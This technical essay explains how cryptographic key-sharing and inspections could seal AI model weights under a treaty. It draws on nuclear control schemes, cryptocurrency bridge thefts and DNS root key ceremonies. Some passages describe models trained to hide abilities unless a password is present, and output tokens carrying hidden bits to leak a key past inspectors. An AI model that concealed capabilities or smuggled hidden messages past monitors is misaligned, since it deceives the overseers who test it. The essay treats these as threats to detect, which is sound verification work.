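Gustavus Simmons, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, worked on this problem in the 1980s, when the rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union. His 1989 conference paper, *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, discusses "treaty controlled actions", actions that two nations have agreed neither may carry out alone. Each nation has a control team at the site, which enters that nation's input only in the circumstances the treaty allows. Each nation decides how many members of its team must agree.

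In a military command, a colonel can always act as a major, so if any two colonels or any three majors can release a missile's launch code, one colonel and two majors should be able to as well. Shamir had already shown how to arrange this by giving senior people more shares. Under a treaty, however, no party can "substitute for any of the others", as Simmons put it, so no number of American officers should be able to replace a Soviet one.

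For two blocs of states, the simplest construction combines a sum with Shamir's scheme. The joint private key s is the sum of two random-looking halves, one for each bloc, and each bloc divides its own half:

s = A + B (mod p)

f_A(x) = A + a_1·x + … , with n_A shares and a quorum of t_A

f_B(x) = B + b_1·x + … , with n_B shares and a quorum of t_B

Opening the file requires key shares from t_A of the first bloc's n_A custodians and t_B of the second bloc's n_B. Destroying n_A − t_A + 1 shares in the first bloc, or n_B − t_B + 1 in the second, leaves too few to open the file, so either bloc can erase the model by itself.

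With the prime 97 and the secret 42, the halves might be 70 and 69, because their sum, 139, leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. Each bloc has three members and a quorum of two. The first bloc uses 70 + 8x and gets the shares 78, 86 and 94. The second uses 69 + 20x and, after reducing modulo 97, gets 89, 12 and 32. If all three members of the first bloc bribe one member of the second, they know their own half, 70, and one share of the other, 89. That share gives them no information about the second half, so the four members still know nothing about the secret. If any four of the six members were enough for a quorum, the same four could have opened the file.

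This works for any two separate groups because of a more general result. In *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons (1991) observed that if a rule requires two groups with no members in common to each meet their own condition, a designer can build a scheme for each group and join them. One example is a treaty between the United States and three allies, in which the United States has a veto and at least two of the allies must also agree.

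The same construction would give the United States its veto over Forethought's model. The United States would hold one half of the key, and the other eight founders would divide the second half with a quorum of five. Opening the model would still take six countries, but one would have to be the United States. The drawback is that the United States could erase the model alone, whereas before it needed three partners.

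Simmons also wanted a way to hand out shares long before anyone might need them. His example is a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime, even all twelve together should be unable to launch. If war threatens, their commander sends one more piece of information, and from then on any two officers can act. Under an AI agreement, an international body could similarly hold back one piece and release it only after a formal vote. Even if all the custodians colluded, they could not open a sealed model in secret. But the body would have a veto, and if it lost its piece, the model would be lost too.

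Dividing the key between two blocs protects each from the other, but it does not protect other countries if the two cooperate. If Washington and Beijing secretly agreed to open a model, a third country could not stop them unless it held a part of the key. Adding a third bloc, with s = A + B + C, would give that bloc a veto, but it would also let one more party destroy the model by erasing its part.

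A bloc's willingness to destroy its key halves may depend on what it has put into storage. If one side has sealed three leading models and the other has sealed a mediocre one, the second side gives up little by destroying its half of every key. Fear of retaliation would restrain it only if it valued its own sealed model. There is no precedent against which to test this reasoning, but it suggests that negotiators should worry about how evenly matched the sealed models are.

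### Choosing the quorum

A low quorum makes collusion easier. If two custodians out of seven can open a model, any of the 21 possible pairs could collude, and the other five may never find out, since decrypting one copy of the file leaves no trace on the other copies. A thief can also target the custodians with the weakest security. Erasure is hard too, because six of the seven custodians would have to destroy their shares.

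Nuclear forces accept low quorums because they fear being unable to act. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the typical military rule requires two of n key holders, with n large enough that two will still be available after combat losses. Nobody needs to open a sealed AI model within minutes, so its custodians can require a higher quorum and spend weeks debating whether to open it. They worry about permanent loss, because a share may have to last for decades.

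Suppose that each of five custodians has a 1% chance per year of losing its share, and that nobody replaces lost shares. A share survives ten years with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. If all five shares are required, the chance of losing the model is 1 − 0.904^5, or about 40%. If any three are enough, the model is lost only when at least three shares are gone, which has a probability of about 0.75%. The last column of the table assumes that a thief also has a 1% chance per year of copying each share.

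| Quorum | Destroyed shares that erase the model | Chance of accidental loss in ten years | Chance that a thief has a quorum after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.04% | 7.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 39.5% | 0.0008% |

Replacing lost shares greatly reduces the risk of losing the model, but only if the key can be rebuilt without every share. With a quorum of three, any three remaining custodians can make a new share for a fourth. If they replaced lost shares every year, the model would be lost only if three shares disappeared in the same year, which has about a one in ten thousand chance of happening over a decade. When all five shares are required, the other four custodians cannot replace a missing one, so the risk stays at 40%. Each custodian could instead back up its share, but each backup would also have to be destroyed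 later.

Dividing the key between blocs also raises the risk of loss. If there are two blocs of three holders and recovery requires two holders from each, the chance of losing the model within ten years is about 5%, compared with 1.4% if any four of the six holders can recover it. Larger blocs would reduce the risk.

When every key holder must take part in decryption, losing one key can make the data unrecoverable. This happened in November 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers. Its annual election used Helios, an online voting system that keeps votes encrypted. Three trustees each held a part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his private key, and the association could not recover the outcome. In its official statement, which Gutmann (2025) posted to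 a cryptography mailing list under the title *When your security is too secure*, the association explained that it had required all three trustees so that no two could collude.

The association held the election again, with seven posts at stake. The trustee resigned from that role, and the association promised a clearly defined procedure for handling keys, heise online's *WTF* reported. It also lowered the quorum to two of three, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). Two trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third, which the old rule was meant to prevent, so the association evidently considered accidents the greater danger. The key was lost even though the trustees were expert cryptographers who had to keep it safe for only about a month. The association could repeat its vote, but a developer that lost its key after deleting every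 other copy of its model would have to train the model again.

A unanimity rule famously worked during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to surface. Its captain believed war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Under a two-of-three rule, Arkhipov alone could not have blocked the launch.

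The choice of quorum therefore depends on whether accidental loss of the weights or unauthorized access to them would be worse. If running the model at all might cause a catastrophe, accidental loss is tolerable and a high quorum makes sense. If the parties expect to use the model again, or a state has handed it over reluctantly, a quorum near the balanced case looks better, with lost shares replaced promptly.

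### Shares that were not held independently

All of these percentages depend on the assumption that custodians fail independently. Cryptocurrency companies have tested that assumption in practice, because they protect large sums of money by requiring several keys to approve a transfer.

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022 players moved money in and out of it through a "bridge", which paid out when five of nine validators, the computers that check transactions, signed a withdrawal. Each validator had its own signing key instead of a share of a joint key, but the five-signature rule likewise prevented any one validator from approving a withdrawal alone. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. An attacker tricked one of its employees, got into its network and obtained four of the five signatures needed.

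The fifth came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO had allowed it to sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 the attacker used it to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). Sky Mavis noticed six days later, after a user could not withdraw funds. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

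Breaking into one company was enough to compromise the five validators the attacker needed. Sky Mavis had chosen a quorum of five because some validators kept falling behind the others, and it raised the quorum to eight after the theft, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Any two of the nine validators could then halt withdrawals by failing or refusing to sign, which made lagging validators a bigger problem than before. Sky Mavis also began adding validators, which addressed the cause of the theft more directly.

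Multichain, another bridge, failed more completely. It used multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers jointly produce a signature without any of them holding the whole key. Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive on 21 May 2023. The rest of the team then discovered that all the MPC servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, which they could not log in to, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that in July more than $130 million left the bridge in unauthorised withdrawals.

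One arrest had both locked out the honest staff and left the money exposed, which a properly divided key should make very unlikely. Customers could not easily have seen the danger in advance. The Fantom Foundation, which sued Multichain in Singapore and won about $2.2 million in damages, argued that the user agreement had promised servers "incapable of one-person control". The MPC scheme may still have been mathematically sound, because the mathematics does not determine who pays for the servers.

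For an AI agreement, inspectors would need to check not only the list of custodians but also who administers each custodian's machines, who supplied them, who can sign in during an emergency, and which temporary permissions have never expired. An organisation that controls several shares should count as one custodian. Seven shares controlled by three organisations give the protection of three custodians at most, and perhaps less if one organisation holds most of the shares needed for a quorum.

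People assigned to make separate checks tend to rely on one another. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live hydrogen bombs from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for 36 hours. Several crews and a control centre should have caught the error before take-off, but the handlers worked from an outdated schedule, others skipped their inspections, and the navigator checked only the wing without the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. Adding more people reduces errors as much as expected only if each person checks independently. Anderson points out that such procedures rest on a tempting calculation, in which five people who each miss a fault one time in ten all miss it only once in 100,000. A custodian asked to approve the opening of a model could likewise assume that four other governments had read the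 request carefully.

Attackers can also deceive all the approvers at once. In February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange whose reserves could move only with the approval of at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves altered what the signers saw on their screens, so the signers approved a different transaction from the one displayed. The thieves did not steal the signers' keys. Custodians who all relied on one supplier's software would be vulnerable to the same trick. They could believe they were unlocking a small model for a safety test while their key shares decrypted the file key of the most dangerous model in storage.

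## Creating and using key shares without a trusted dealer

The dealer in Shamir's scheme knows the whole key and could keep a copy. The dealer could then still open the file after the custodians had destroyed all seven of their shares. Inspecting the shares would not reveal the copy.

Distributed key generation needs no trusted dealer. Each custodian picks a random number and distributes shares of it among all the custodians. The joint private key is the sum of these random numbers, but nobody ever computes that sum.

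### Making a key that nobody has seen

The custodians need to check each other's shares without seeing each other's secrets. They can use powers of a fixed number g, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime p. Anyone who knows a can quickly compute g^a mod p, but if p is well chosen, no ordinary computer can recover a from the result in a reasonable time. Recovering a is called the discrete logarithm problem. The powers of g repeat after q steps, so the custodians do arithmetic on the shares themselves modulo q.

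An example with p = 23 and g = 2 is small enough to check by hand. Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so q = 11. Three custodians want a quorum of two.

1. Each custodian i picks a random polynomial f_i(x) = a_i0 + a_i1·x + …, with as many coefficients as the quorum. Custodian 1 picks 3 + 5x, custodian 2 picks 9 + 3x and custodian 3 picks 4 + 8x. Their contributions to the joint key are the constants 3, 9 and 4.
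2. Each publishes a commitment to every coefficient, A_ik = g^(a_ik) mod p. Custodian 1 publishes 2^3 = 8 and 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9.
3. Each privately sends f_i(j) to every other custodian j.
4. Each custodian checks what it received against the sender's commitments.
5. A custodian whose check fails complains publicly. The sender must then publish the disputed value, and if it refuses or the value is still wrong, the others drop its contribution.
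6. Each custodian adds up the values it holds. The sum is its key share.

| Dealt by | Contribution | Value for custodian 1 | Value for custodian 2 | Value for custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Custodian 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Custodian 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Sum (mod 11) | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 |

The key shares are 10, 4 and 9. The joint private key is 5, but no custodian ever sees the whole "Contribution" column. Anyone can compute the joint public key by multiplying the published commitments to the constants and taking the remainder after dividing by 23: 8 × 6 × 16 = 768, which leaves 9. This equals 2^5 mod 23, so it matches the private key.

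The check in step 4 comes from Paul Feldman, who published it in 1987. Custodian j accepts a value from custodian i if

g^(f_i(j)) = A_i0 × A_i1^j × A_i2^(j²) × … (mod p)

Custodian 2 received the value 2 from custodian 1, so the left side is 2^2 = 4. The right side is 8 × 9^2 = 648, which also leaves a remainder of 4. If custodian 1 had sent 3 instead, the left side would have been 8 and custodian 2 would have complained. Without this check, a saboteur could hand out values that don't all lie on one polynomial. The custodians might discover this only years later, when different quorums tried to open the model and got different keys.

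Plain Shamir shares are safe against unlimited computing power, but publishing a public key weakens that guarantee. The joint public key determines the private key, so someone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could compute the private key without any shares.

### How a custodian can cheat during key generation

Torben Pedersen described this way of generating a key in 1991, and many systems adopted it. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that a few dishonest participants can influence which key the method produces.

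A custodian that publishes its commitments last can try different contributions until the joint public key has a property it wants. Even if everyone publishes at the same moment, two colluding custodians can still influence the key. They compute it with and without the contribution of one of them. If they prefer the key without it, one complains about the contributor, who refuses to answer, and the other custodians drop the contribution. In the small example, the public key is 9 with custodian 3's contribution and 2 without it. If the colluders want an even key, having two keys to choose from raises their chance of getting one from one half to three quarters.

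This does not tell the cheats the private key, but it makes some keys more likely than others, and the usual security proofs assume that every key is equally likely. Gennaro and colleagues found that Pedersen's version is still good enough for some systems whose security follows from the discrete logarithm problem alone, including a type of digital signature. The security of the encryption that custodians would use depends on a stronger assumption, so they should not rely on that result.

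To fix this, the custodians first publish commitments that mix in a second random number and so reveal nothing about the contributions. They publish the ordinary commitments only after they have settled whose contributions count, when dropping out can no longer change the key. The extra messages hardly matter to governments that generate a key once every few years.

High quorums create a more serious danger, because proofs for such protocols often assume that most participants are honest. Suppose the quorum is five of seven custodians, and four collude. The last of the four waits for the other six contributions, picks a number z, and publishes g^z divided by the product of the others' commitments. The joint public key is then g^z, and the four know the private key z although they are one custodian short of a quorum. The last custodian doesn't know the number behind its own commitment, but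 it only has to pass the checks of the three honest custodians, and a polynomial with five coefficients leaves enough freedom to do that.

The defence is to make each custodian prove that it knows its own contribution, which it can do without revealing it by using a zero-knowledge proof. An agreement that sets its quorum above half of the custodians should require these proofs and a protocol proven secure against a dishonest majority.

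### Decrypting while the private key stays in pieces

ElGamal encryption works well with keys made this way. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and computes two numbers using the joint public key y:

c_1 = g^r and c_2 = m × y^r (mod p)

Dividing c_2 by y^r gives back m. If x is the joint private key, then y^r = c_1^x, so someone who held x could compute it directly. The custodians hold only shares s_i of x, so each computes a partial decryption, d_i = c_1^(s_i). Whoever collects a quorum of these raises each to the multiplier λ_i that the same custodians would use to recover a Shamir secret, and multiplies the results:

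d_1^(λ_1) × d_2^(λ_2) × … = c_1^x = y^r (mod p)

In the small example, suppose the message is 3 and r is 4. Then c_1 = 16, y^r = 6 and c_2 = 18. Custodian 1 computes 16^10 (mod 23) and gets 13, and custodian 2 computes 16^4 (mod 23) and gets 9. Their multipliers are 2 and −1, so the collector computes 13² ÷ 9 (mod 23). This equals 6, because 6 × 9 and 13² both leave a remainder of 8. Dividing 18 by 6 gives the message, 3. Neither custodian revealed its share, and nobody computed the private key, 5.

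In practice, the sealing machine would derive an ordinary 256-bit key from y^r and use it to encrypt the file key. The custodians do the same small amount of work whether the model takes up one terabyte or ten, because they never handle the weights.

A custodian could sabotage decryption by sending a wrong partial decryption, d_i. Anyone can compute g^(s_i) for each custodian from the key-generation commitments, so each custodian attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same exponent, s_i, to compute d_i. The collector discards any partial decryption without a valid proof. Without these proofs, the custodians would know only that decryption had failed, and might try many combinations of partial decryptions before finding the custodian responsible.

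ElGamal on its own is also vulnerable to disguised requests. Someone with a dangerous model's encrypted file key could raise its c_1 to a secret power and submit the result as part of a training exercise. The custodians would not recognize the number and would process it, and the attacker could then undo the power and recover the file key. To prevent this, whoever encrypts a file key should attach a proof that they know r. An attacker who altered someone else's ciphertext could not produce this proof because they would not know r.

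*SplitKey* (Laud, Pankova and colleagues, 2026) includes such a proof in a scheme for two parties. Decrypting a 32-byte message, the size of a file key, takes one party's computer 117 milliseconds and the other's 39, not counting network delays. The encrypted message is 3,758 bytes. The decryption software is still a prototype, but the company behind it, Cybernetica, has provided the technology for a related signing service in the Baltic states since 2016. That service has 3.7 million active users.

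Laud and colleagues designed the scheme for phone users who don't want the helping server to know which credential they are decrypting, so the phone disguises the ciphertext before sending it. For arms control, the scheme would need one change, which is to remove this disguise, because a government should not apply its key share without knowing which model it is helping to open.

### Refreshing the shares

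Custodians can follow Shamir's advice to change their shares regularly without a dealer. Each picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, gives each custodian a value from it, and adds the values it receives to its old share. Because the constant terms are zero, the joint private key stays the same. The others can check that each constant term is zero because its commitment must then be g^0 = 1.

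If the three polynomials in the small example add up to 4x, the shares 10, 4 and 9 become 3, 1 and 10. Custodians 1 and 2 can still recover the private key, since 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The public key is unchanged, so no one has to re-encrypt the weights or the file key.

Refreshing the shares stops a thief who collects them one at a time only if the thief no longer has access to the custodian's computer when the new share arrives. Old shares also remain dangerous because each generation still works on its own. After ten yearly refreshes, a five-of-seven group has created eleven generations of shares, and any five surviving shares from the same generation can decrypt the model. Destroying the latest shares erases the model only if the custodians also destroyed at least three shares from each earlier generation.

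Suppose each old share has a 5% chance of surviving by accident. The chance that five or more survive from a given generation is about six in a million, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations is about one in 17,000. But if five governments routinely back up everything on their computers, they keep a quorum from every generation and the refreshes achieve nothing.

### When a custodian leaves or joins

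A quorum of current custodians can also issue shares to a different group. Each treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new group with a new polynomial h_i, where h_i(0) = s_i. New custodian j combines what it receives using the usual multipliers:

new share of j = λ_1·h_1(j) + λ_2·h_2(j) + … (mod q)

Suppose custodian 3 leaves the small group after the refresh and custodian 4 joins. Custodian 1 splits its share with the polynomial 3 + 4x, and custodian 2 splits its share with 1 + 7x. The new shares for custodians 1, 2 and 4 are 6, 7 and 9, and any two of them still reconstruct the secret, 5. The new group can check that the old custodians split their real shares, because each commitment to h_i(0) must equal the known value g^(s_i).

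The new polynomials can have more or fewer coefficients than the old ones, so the group can change its quorum at the same time. The departing custodian doesn't need to cooperate, which matters if it leaves on bad terms. But it may keep its old share, so in a five-of-seven group at least three of the six remaining custodians must destroy their old shares so that fewer than five remain.

Any quorum can use this procedure without the others' consent. Five of the seven custodians could issue new shares only to themselves, destroy their old ones and exclude the other two. Those two could not have blocked an opening anyway, but they could no longer take part in any later vote that needed their shares. Nothing in the cryptography prevents this, so a treaty would have to forbid it.

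### How far the methods are standardised

NIST has standards for ordinary encryption and signatures, but none yet for dividing their keys among several parties in this way. In January 2026 it invited researchers to submit designs for threshold cryptography, the field's name for these methods. The field covers key generation and decryption as well as signing. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the aim as a public collection of reference material that could inform later recommendations. Submitters must provide open-source code and prove their schemes secure against participants who actively cheat. They must also discuss how a group could recover from an attacker who moves from one participant to another, the problem that refreshing the shares addresses.

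Teams first submit short previews of their plans. By October 2026, NIST had listed 60. Forty include signing, which cryptocurrency companies use to approve payments, but only seven include the public-key encryption that custodians of a sealed model would need. NIST had planned to receive complete submissions by 19 October and publish a first report around 2027, but it then postponed confirming the submission deadlines until after the last preview talks on 13 October.

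Another drawback of ElGamal for long-term storage is that a large quantum computer could break it. NIST plans to disallow public-key methods with this weakness by 2035, though Brandão and Peralta note that it may still allow them in combination with a quantum-resistant method. Several previews propose quantum-resistant threshold decryption. Amber and Adamas use lattices, which also underlie NIST's main new standards, and THQC divides the key of HQC, an encryption method that NIST is standardising. *PQarrots* (Borin, 2026) announced Kea, a scheme based on maps between elliptic curves, and a way to generate its keys without a dealer.

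Lattice schemes are harder to divide among participants than ElGamal. Decryption gives the message plus a small error that depends on the private key, so the partial results can leak information unless the participants hide them with extra noise. The standard lattice signature method, ML-DSA, discards signing attempts that fail certain tests and starts again, which *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) identifies as a complication when several parties sign together.

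Key generation is further along. *TALUS* (2026), by Leo Kao and Raymond Chang, includes a way to create Shamir shares of an ML-DSA key without a dealer. But its signing method shows why custodians should be wary of new designs. According to NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), other work described an attack that could recover the key from an earlier version, and Kao and Chang changed the technique in response. They updated their slides in September, two months after presenting the scheme.

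Threshold-signing code already in use has also had flaws that leaked keys. In some cryptocurrency wallets, a dishonest participant could send malformed numbers and learn a little about another participant's key share from each response, until it had the whole share. Developers fixed such flaws by adding missing proofs that the numbers were well formed, and by making the software stop after a suspicious failure instead of trying again. Custodians would decrypt far less often than a wallet signs, so an attacker would have fewer chances to learn anything, though each exercise would add another.

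If the parties to an agreement could not wait for quantum-resistant threshold decryption, they could use a simpler arrangement. The sealing machine already has the file key while it encrypts the weights, so it could split that key with Shamir's scheme and encrypt each piece to a different custodian's ordinary quantum-resistant key. This uses only established methods, and a custodian could permanently give up its piece by destroying its own private key and any decrypted copy of the piece. But the custodians would have to keep a separate set of pieces for every model, and they would need a way to check that the machine had split the key correctly.

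### Sixteen years of root key ceremonies

The Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates internet names into addresses, has relied on shared control of a key since 2010. Computers use this root key signing key to check that information from the top of the directory is genuine. About four times a year, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) uses it to sign the working keys for the coming months, at a ceremony in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. The private key stays inside hardware security modules, which use it without releasing it. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how IANA keeps the modules in locked safes inside locked rooms.

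IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. A separate group of seven holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them are needed to recover it. No one in either group may come from ICANN, which is IANA's parent organisation, or from Verisign, which maintains the root's working keys.

The arrangement does have a dealer, because a module creates the key and splits the backup key into shares. Outsiders are meant to trust the result because they can watch the procedure. For the February 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) offers the annotated script, the computer logs, a copy of the signing computer's operating system and footage from three cameras. These records are good evidence that people followed the script, but they can't show what happens inside a module, so a government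 that suspected the manufacturer would want distributed key generation as well.

IANA does not use a new key until every copy has reached its destination. If it loses track of a package on the way, it treats the key inside as compromised and never uses it. Custodians of AI models should likewise distribute and test their shares before any developer seals a model and deletes the original. If a package is lost, they will have to hold another ceremony, but the developer will still have the model.

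The policy also requires each holder of a backup share to prove once a year that they still have it. It has different recovery plans for the permanent loss of two to four shares and the loss of more than four. Anyone who found five lost shares would have a quorum.

Most of the mishaps so far have been mundane. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff found that a safe would not open, which caused the first delay in ten years. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) told users that the service would continue and mentioned that a complete replica of the facility exists in Virginia. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reported that a locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock while staff took turns on guard.

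The next ceremony fell during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when the officers could not travel. Domain Incite (2020) reported that the existing signatures would expire in July, causing DNS checks to fail. One option was to drill open the deposit boxes that held the officers' credentials. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the system. In the end, officers mailed their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident bags, and ICANN staff used them in California while the officers watched by video. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of the usual three.

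It was a sensible solution, but it showed that the officers' control depended on the operator's good faith. The boxes were in the operator's building, and the operator could have drilled them open without the officers' consent. Custodians who each keep a real key share in their own country would have a stronger veto, because the operator could not compute a missing partial decryption. They would also have a harder time in an emergency, because there would be no physical workaround if too few of them could take part.

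Replacing the root key has taken much longer than planned. ICANN intended to change it every three years, but postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 after confusing signals about whether users' systems were ready. The pandemic then disrupted the schedule. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that IANA generated another key in 2023 but had to retire it before use because the manufacturer no longer supported IANA's security modules. IANA switched manufacturers and made a new key, which took over on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's report that the change went as planned, although some systems had problems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

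A sealed model might have to outlast several generations of such hardware, and its custodians would have less practice than IANA's officers, who hold a ceremony every quarter and so soon discover a jammed safe or a lost key. A model's key shares might go unused for ten years. Custodians could hold a yearly exercise in which they jointly create a random test message, encrypt it with the joint public key and decrypt it. Each custodian's partial decryption, with its proof, would show that the custodian still has a working share, but not how many copies of it exist.

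## Sealing the declared model under inspection

Once the custodians have created and tested their joint key, a developer can bring in a model for sealing. This section assumes the agreement's inventory already lists the model, so everyone knows which file to expect. Nobody can tell from the encrypted file whether it contains a frontier model, an old one or nothing of use, so inspectors have to check the sealing as it happens. Sealing one file takes seven steps, and somebody could cheat at each one.

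| Step | Who could cheat | How the others would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights | The developer, by swapping the file afterwards | Inspectors compute the hash again before testing and before encryption |
| 2. Inspectors run the model on test prompts | The developer, with a decoy; an inspector, by smuggling out weights | The answers must match the model's earlier ones; only short verdicts leave the room, and the developer reads them first |
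| 3. Every party contributes random bits to the file key | A party that wants to choose the key; a machine that ignores the contributions | One honest contribution keeps the key secret; the parties audit a random sample of keys |
| 4. A machine encrypts the weights | The machine's maker, with false encryption | A rival's machine repeats the work, and the results must be identical |
| 5. The machine wraps the file key under the joint key | The machine's maker, with predictable random numbers | The audit in step 3 covers the wrapping too |
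| 6. The parties publish a hash of the ciphertext | A storage site, by replacing or damaging its copy | Anyone can hash a copy and compare |
| 7. Inspectors wipe the machine | Whoever can reach its memory | The parties watch, then destroy the memory chips |

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string, and with a good function nobody can find a second file that produces the same string. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights commits itself to one exact file without revealing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests using such a hash as a model's fingerprint, and computing it with several functions in case one proves weak.

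This hash identifies only exact copies. If a developer slightly rounded one weight out of a trillion, the model would behave the same but have a different hash. Inspectors can therefore use the hash to confirm that they sealed the file they tested, but not to rule out that a slightly different file on another disk is the same model.

### Telling the model from a decoy

Even a developer that kept a secret copy of its model might prefer to seal a decoy, because its rivals would get the model if a quorum later opened the real file. Tests of the sealed file can't reveal the secret copy, but they guard against a decoy, which would defeat the purpose of preserving the weights. Researchers would study the wrong model, and states that had sealed their own models honestly would receive nothing comparable in return.

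If the public has used a model, its earlier answers are the best evidence of its identity. Before the sealing, inspectors could collect answers through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer could not recognise their questions and send them to a different model. After the developer had committed to its file, the inspectors would run that file on the same prompts and compare the answers.

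The same model often answers the same prompt differently, which complicates the comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six obstacles to reproducing answers exactly and offers a fix for each. Models choose words partly at random, so the developer has to record the starting number, or seed, of its random number generator. Some models route a request through different parts of the network depending on the other requests in the batch, so inspectors have to replay the whole batch.

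Rounding also causes differences. A chip that kept three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, so the order of additions matters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that much AI software already gives identical results if the hardware, low-level code and batch size stay the same. It also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that keeps a frontier model's results identical even when the batch changes. Exact replay therefore looks feasible, but only if developers saved the settings when the model gave its original answers. An agreement would have to require developers to save them well before the first sealing.

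If a decoy answers a fraction f of prompts differently from the declared model, k random prompts will expose it with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the developer has damaged the model in a way that affects 1% of prompts, testing 300 random prompts gives a 95% chance of detecting it. But if the developer has damaged only one dangerous skill, which affects one prompt in a million, even 3,000 random prompts give only a 0.3% chance. Inspectors therefore also need prompts that test the abilities that put the model above the agreement's limit, and they should keep these prompts secret until the developer has committed to its file.

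Harack and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to hide some abilities unless the prompt contains a password, and that known tests might not find them. Their main concern is a dangerous model passing as a harmless one. If a sealed model had such a password, only the developer could use it fully after a joint opening. Earlier public answers help guard against this, because the sealed file must show the same abilities without a password.

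If a developer has used a model only internally, outsiders have no earlier answers from it, so inspectors would have to rely on training records. The developer would publish hashes of the checkpoints it saved during training, and the inspectors would choose a stretch at random, repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results. Baker and colleagues caution that a developer might be able to fake such records, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10^25 operations takes 10^23 operations. A thousand chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about three days.

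### Testing a file without taking it away

No developer will hand a rival's inspectors a readable copy of its best model. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", in which the two sides divide control of the test. The inspecting side supplies, secures and operates the chips, so the developer cannot rig them. People the developer trusts control the surrounding room. They block cables and radio signals, search everyone who leaves, and check that only the agreed information gets out, which in the strictest version is a single yes or no.

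A proposal from August 2026 extends Cankaya and colleagues' work with a similar audit room inside the developer's data centre. A computer from each side receives the weights and everything needed to repeat a chosen calculation. The data arrive as light through an optical splitter, a glass component with no electronics, so neither computer is wired to the other. The inspectors' computer may analyse the material in any way, but it sends out only a signed verdict, which the developer sees before passing it on. If the inspectors' computer can't reproduce the result, a neutral party's computer could settle the dispute.

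The proposal is meant for routine checks on how a data centre uses AI, but it would also suit a sealing. Inspectors would replay old answers instead of a random sample of recent ones.

Software makes a better examiner than a person because its memory can be erased after the inspection. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The files' owner limits the number of questions, and the audit stops if a file does not match its recorded hash.

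These limits protect the weights much better than they would protect a file key. An answer chosen from four options carries two bits, so leaking a 1 TB model would take four trillion answers, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only 128. Free text is riskier. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (word fragment) of a model's output, even when inspectors can replay that output. At that rate, a file key fits into 2,560 tokens, or about four pages. The inspectors should therefore finish testing before anyone creates the file key, and the computers that ran the test should never receive it.

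The two sides also have to agree on a location. Harack and colleagues favour a data centre run by a third country or an international institution, with both sides monitoring it. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device there if it feared a raid, so the developer should keep the original until the sealed file has passed every check.

### A hidden message in a Soviet signature

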